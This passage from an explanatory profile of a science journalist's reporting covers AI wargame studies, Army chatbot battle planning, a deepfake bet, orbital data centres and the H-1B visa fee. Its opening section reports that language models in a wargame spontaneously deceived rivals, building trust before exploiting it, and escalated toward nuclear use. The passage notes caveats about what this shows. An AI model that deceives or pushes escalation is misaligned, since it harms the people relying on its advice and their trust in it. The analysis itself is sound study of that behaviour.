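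Payne calls this deception spontaneous, and the models had no instructions to lie. But the rules let them announce one move publicly and secretly choose another, much as poker lets players hide their cards. The result shows that the models can build trust with a rival in a game and then exploit it. It is much weaker evidence that they would deceive the people they work for.

### How much do these games say about war?

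One objection is that the scenarios were extreme. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) pointed out that the simulated governments often faced a first strike or annihilation, and concluded that the findings can't be extrapolated to the real world. Rivera and colleagues had been similarly cautious about their own study, which they called a proof of concept.

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argued that wargames are meant to show how people think under pressure, so a game with only AI players provides information about AI models but not about how a human crisis would unfold.

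They were not surprised that the models escalated, either. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The doubts officials express in private rarely appear in the public texts that developers use to train LLMs. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar cause two years earlier. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, for instance by training a model on more writing about how wars end. Panda and Reddie also wrote that Payne blames training with human feedback for the escalation, but his hypothesis is nearly the opposite.

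Their main point is right, but the results are still relevant, because officers who ask a chatbot for advice need to know how it behaves under pressure. Payne made this argument to Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He said that nobody is handing a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that armed forces already use chatbots to advise human strategists.

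That use has grown a great deal since Hsu's article. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. In June 2026, court filings revealed that the military had used a version of xAI's Grok in its operations against Iran, as part of a system that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At that speed, the risk Koch warned about, that people will defer to the machine, matters more than whether a human formally has the final say.

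### Chatbots as battle planners

Hsu's interest in military simulations goes back to his years at Live Science, where he wrote *For the U.S. Military, Video Games Get Serious*, a story about games that help train recruits and veterans but may distort the reality of war.

In early 2024 New Scientist reported on an experiment that tested chatbots in a war game. The byline is unconfirmed, so Hsu may not have written the story. According to The Indian Panorama's *US army experimenting with generative AI chatbots in war games*, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory gave two versions of GPT-4 information about the terrain and the forces on each side, and military lessons on attack and defence. The chatbots' mission was to destroy the enemy and seize an objective, and they immediately produced several possible plans. The researchers also tested two AI systems based on older technology.

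*US Army tests AI chatbot battle planning ability in war game simulation* (Bello, 2024) reported that the chatbots planned quickly but suffered more casualties than the other AI agents. This test measured competence, while the nuclear wargames tested judgement, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other. A planner that wins more battles with fewer losses would also be more persuasive when it recommends escalation.

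The Army has continued to work on planning tools of this kind. The U.S. Army article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a test system that lets leaders direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. The Army plans to refine it with feedback from soldiers and study which skills human planners will still need.

### A bet on political deepfakes

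In 2018, Hsu covered a bet among AI researchers about political deepfakes. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, which a blog reproduced without a byline, is probably the opening of his story. The researchers bet on whether, by the end of that year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The US midterm elections were due that November. Those who bet "yes" stood to win Manhattan cocktails, and those who bet "no" stood to win tropical tiki drinks.

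Deepfake technology was then new to the public. In December 2017 an anonymous user calling himself "DeepFakes" had put celebrities' faces on the bodies of actors in pornographic videos, and most of the amateur videos that followed were also pornographic. The article explained that the method trains two neural networks against each other. One generates fake images of a person, the other classifies images as real or fake, and the first uses those results to make better fakes.

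Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, thought there was obviously money to be made from political fakes and asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

As far as is known, no video met the terms by the deadline, so those who bet against one won. But the bet was a narrow test of the danger because it counted views, which measure how far a video has spread, not how many people believed it or changed their vote. A fake that fooled 100,000 voters in a close race would not have met the terms, nor would one that humiliated a private citizen. The bet also excluded the pornographic deepfakes that were already harming people in 2018.

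## What has he reported about the electricity and workers that AI needs?

In December 2025 Hsu wrote in Scientific American about companies that want to run AI in orbit. *Data Centers in Space Aren't as Wild as They Sound* began with the electricity needs of data centres, the buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI models. Hsu reported that data centres would account for nearly half the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030, and that their power needs worldwide could double by the end of the decade. Their share of all the electricity Americans use is far smaller than their share of the growth.

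Some local officials had begun to resist new data centres because the facilities take up land, strain the grid and use water for cooling. Some technology executives saw putting data centres in orbit as a way to avoid fights over permits.

### Why put a data centre in orbit?

The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. Most proposals use a dawn-to-dusk orbit, in which a satellite stays above the line between day and night and its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Sunlight is also stronger above the atmosphere, at about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 1,000 on the ground at midday under a clear sky. A panel in a sunny place on Earth gets the equivalent of full sun about a quarter of the time, so the same panel in orbit would collect around five times as much energy a year.

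Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hsu that solar-powered data centres in space could solve the long-standing problem of powering data centres without high carbon emissions. Google had announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites carrying the company's AI chips, and planned a demonstration for 2027. China had begun launching a "space data center" constellation, and the European Union was studying the idea.

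The start-up Starcloud had the most ambitious plan in the article. It had just launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and hoped to follow it with a data centre that would need five gigawatts by 2035, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so five gigawatts would run about seven million of them. Solar panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 15 square kilometres to supply that much power.

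### Heat, radiation and the price of a launch

Lee also explained why the engineering is difficult. Radiation in space can corrupt data and damage chips, so the hardware needs shielding or software that corrects the errors. Cooling is also harder because, without air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre, so Starcloud's five gigawatts would need at least 3.6 square kilometres of radiator, even with both sides giving off heat. Shielding and radiators also add to the weight that rockets must lift.

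Hsu treated launch costs as the decisive obstacle. Google's team estimated that they would have to fall below $200 a kilogram by 2035 for its plan to make sense. Hsu didn't give the current price for comparison. A fully loaded Falcon Heavy, one of SpaceX's largest rockets, cost about $1,500 a kilogram at its list price.

A rough calculation shows why the target has to be so low. An H100 running constantly for five years uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost around $2,450 at 8 cents each. That is the most a company could save on electricity by moving the chip into orbit. The saving would pay to launch about 12 kilograms per chip at $200 a kilogram, or 1.6 kilograms at $1,500, including the chip's share of the panels and radiators. Starcloud's first satellite used 60 kilograms for one chip, though a large data centre would need much less per chip. The calculation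 leaves out the cost of building the satellites, which would count against orbit, and the cost of land and buildings on Earth, which would count in its favour.

The chips also wear out or become obsolete. Hsu reported that operators would have to replace them every five or six years, so they would have to keep launching new ones.

### Would it be cleaner?

Starcloud estimated that a solar-powered data centre in space could have a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground running on natural gas. But researchers at Saarland University in Germany calculated in a paper called *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* that an orbital data centre could cause about ten times the emissions of one on Earth. Their figure includes rocket launches and hardware burning up as it falls back through the atmosphere.

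The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 if they use the same baseline, but they may not. Starcloud's comparison with gas favours orbit, because many data centres on Earth use cleaner electricity. If the Saarland team's data centre on Earth emitted only a tenth as much as a gas-powered one, the estimates would differ by a factor of ten. Even then, the Saarland figures would make an orbital data centre no cleaner than a gas-powered one on Earth. Hsu gave both results without this comparison, which readers needed to judge the dispute.

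Andreas Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, told Hsu that most of the extra emissions came from rocket stages and hardware burning up on re-entry. The burning creates pollutants that can damage the ozone layer, a harm that isn't included in a count of carbon alone.

Astronomers had other objections. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said the data centres would be visible only around dawn and dusk, but Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina in Canada, pointed out that some observers look for asteroids that come near Earth at twilight. Lawler also worried about debris in orbit and debris falling to the ground. Hsu wrote a separate story about crowded orbits that winter, which Scientific American introduced with the finding that satellites typically have less than a week to avoid a crash.

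### Orbital plans in 2026

Starcloud made some progress after the article. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in April that the company had run a version of Google's Gemini model on its satellite and planned to launch a second satellite in October with 100 times the power. The Gemini test showed that an ordinary AI chip can work in orbit, at least for some months, but provided little evidence about cost, which was Hsu's main doubt. If the first satellite generated about a kilowatt, the five-gigawatt data centre would still need 50,000 times the power of the second.

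Expectations for data centres in space rose much faster than the hardware developed. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a feasibility study published in May 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, quoted Elon Musk's claim that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Google's target date for cheap launches was 2035. The study identified the cost of energy as the main argument for orbit, and noted that companies there did not yet face the same permitting rules as on the ground.

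Avoiding those rules may be worth more than cheap power. A company that has bought chips but can't get a grid connection loses money every month they sit idle, so it might pay extra for electricity it can have sooner. Johnston made this argument to WYSU and predicted that within six months companies would be leaving chips in warehouses because they couldn't power them. His company sells the alternative, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. Getting power in orbit would have to be faster than the options on the ground. WYSU reported that some companies were building their own gas turbines and others were investing in nuclear technology.

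The interest in nuclear power is a change from 2021, when Hsu wrote about the industry ten years after the Fukushima accident. That story's subheading suggested that nuclear power was heading for a slow decline for economic reasons. AI companies that badly need steady electricity have since become customers, though much work remains between an investment and a working reactor.

Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) reported a possible solution to the size problem. Rendezvous Robotics had demonstrated magnetic tiles that assemble themselves, so a large structure would not have to fit inside one rocket. But Axios listed launch costs, maintenance and cooling as remaining difficulties, much as Hsu had. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Starcloud still needed very large, light and cheap radiators. It also reported that sending large amounts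 of data to and from orbit quickly would be difficult, which Hsu had not mentioned.

He had called orbital data centres mostly an idea, with a few small prototypes and many ambitious slide decks, and that judgement was therefore still sound in mid-2026. The headline's claim that they "aren't as wild as they sound" fits the physics better than the economics.

### A $100,000 fee for skilled workers

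AI companies also need workers, many of whom come from abroad. Employers in the United States can hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, which last a few years. Congress limits the total number of new visas for most employers to 85,000 a year, and the government holds a lottery because more people apply than the limit allows. Universities and other non-profit organisations are exempt from the limit.

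In September 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which had previously cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000. Economic Innovation Group's *H 1B FAQ* (2025) explained that the order barred entry to the country unless the employer paid. Renewals were exempt.

Hsu covered the change in *How Trump's new H-1B fee will hurt Silicon Valley and AI startups*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 3 October 2025. The experts he quoted included Luke Koslosky of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET described the article in less certain terms than its headline, as examining how the fee, together with a plan to select applicants by wage, could undermine American leadership in AI by restricting access to foreign talent.

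The government adopted the second change on 29 December 2025, when it announced a "Weighted Selection Process" for the next lottery, the National Law Review reported. Applicants in the highest of four wage levels get four entries, and those in the lowest get one. This might help AI companies that pay very high salaries, but it is worse for a young start-up that pays partly in shares, because the wage level depends on salary.

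### Who could afford it?

The fee is the same for a small start-up as for Google. Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Fees Pose Threats to AI Startups' Access to Talent* (2025) reported that industry officials and lobbyists thought small companies would find it harder to absorb. Spread over the three years before a renewal, the fee adds about $33,000 a year to the cost of an employee. A start-up that had raised $2 million, for example, would spend 5 per cent of it on one visa. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a post quoted by Allwork.Space that "early teams can't swallow that tax".

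Shawn Shen, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Memories.AI, disagreed, saying in *Trump's H-1B overhaul could kneecap startups in the talent wars* that an extra $100,000 was well worth it for the right person. His co-founder, who had an H-1B visa, had landed in the United States just a few hours before the fee's deadline, when the White House had not yet clarified that existing holders would not have to pay. Shen's argument works better for exceptional researchers, whose pay can make the fee look small, than for the ordinary engineers a start-up also needs.

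Economists disagree mostly about who bears the fee's cost. Marks, an economist interviewed by Northeastern Global News, expected employers and workers to split it according to how easily an employer could hire an American instead. If plenty of Americans could do the job, foreign workers might have to accept wages as much as $100,000 lower. AI specialists are scarce, so their employers would probably pay most of the fee. Marks added that large companies could avoid it by keeping jobs abroad, or by hiring people at a foreign subsidiary and transferring them on another type of visa, neither of which a start-up with one office can do.

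There is some evidence that companies move jobs abroad. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School found in 2023 that each H-1B rejection led American multinationals to hire 0.4 people abroad on average, as Allwork.Space reported. For some firms, the figure was 0.9. The jobs went especially to China, India and Canada. Glennon studied limits on visas rather than a fee, and companies that already had foreign offices, so the result applies better to Google than to a start-up, which may simply not hire a worker it can't bring in.

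An exemption for foreign citizens already in the US on student visas greatly reduced the fee's likely effect on AI. According to *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (Singh, 2026), they make up a large share of new H-1B recipients. Many AI researchers move from an American university to an American company this way. The immigration service set out the exemption on 20 October 2025, more than two weeks after Hsu's article appeared.

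### What became of the fee

Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the fee. One federal judge upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the Association of American Universities. According to the law firm Littler, the judge found that it fell within the president's authority over who enters the country. In June 2026 another judge, Leo Sorokin, struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. He considered it a tax that Congress had never authorised.

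The ruling was soon put on hold, so the government could still charge the fee for most of the next few weeks. The University of Michigan told its staff in *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026) that this pause ended on 24 July. Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that an appeals court refused that day to suspend Sorokin's ruling any longer.

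By then the fee had been in force for about ten months, including during the March lottery. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reported a 92 per cent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which supply workers to other businesses. Critics of the visa often accuse these firms of using it for cheap labour. The weighted lottery began in the same year and made lower-paid applicants less likely to win, so the fall can't be attributed to the fee alone. The figure also doesn't cover AI start-ups.

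In August 2026 the government tried a different legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a $103,265 charge to help pay for running the immigration system. It would apply to every petition that counts towards the annual limit, which appears to include those for students already in the country. That would make it considerably worse for AI start-ups than the original charge. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, it would raise almost $8.8 billion a year. The department estimated that 11,051 small businesses, 76 per cent of those it analysed, would face a significant economic impact, Fortune (2026) reported.

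Trump also extended the original order in September, while Sorokin's ruling still blocked the government from collecting the fee. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) gave the new end date as 21 September 2027. Singh reported that appeals in both cases were still pending.

### Hsu's own view

On Bluesky, Hsu wrote that the visa changes would almost certainly have serious consequences for American competitiveness in AI. This was his own opinion, whereas the Bulletin article was reporting that drew on outside experts. He still reports on work visas, so his opinion is useful for readers to know.

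The evidence supports the direction of his prediction, but not as much certainty as he expressed. A high fee makes foreign specialists more expensive, and start-ups have the fewest ways to avoid it. But the exemption for students protected an important source of AI researchers, and the courts stopped the fee within a year. "Competitiveness" can also refer to either the country or its companies. If Google hires an engineer in Bangalore instead of California, the United States loses a job and some expertise, but an American company still has the engineer. Singh reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already moving to expand in India as visa rules changed.
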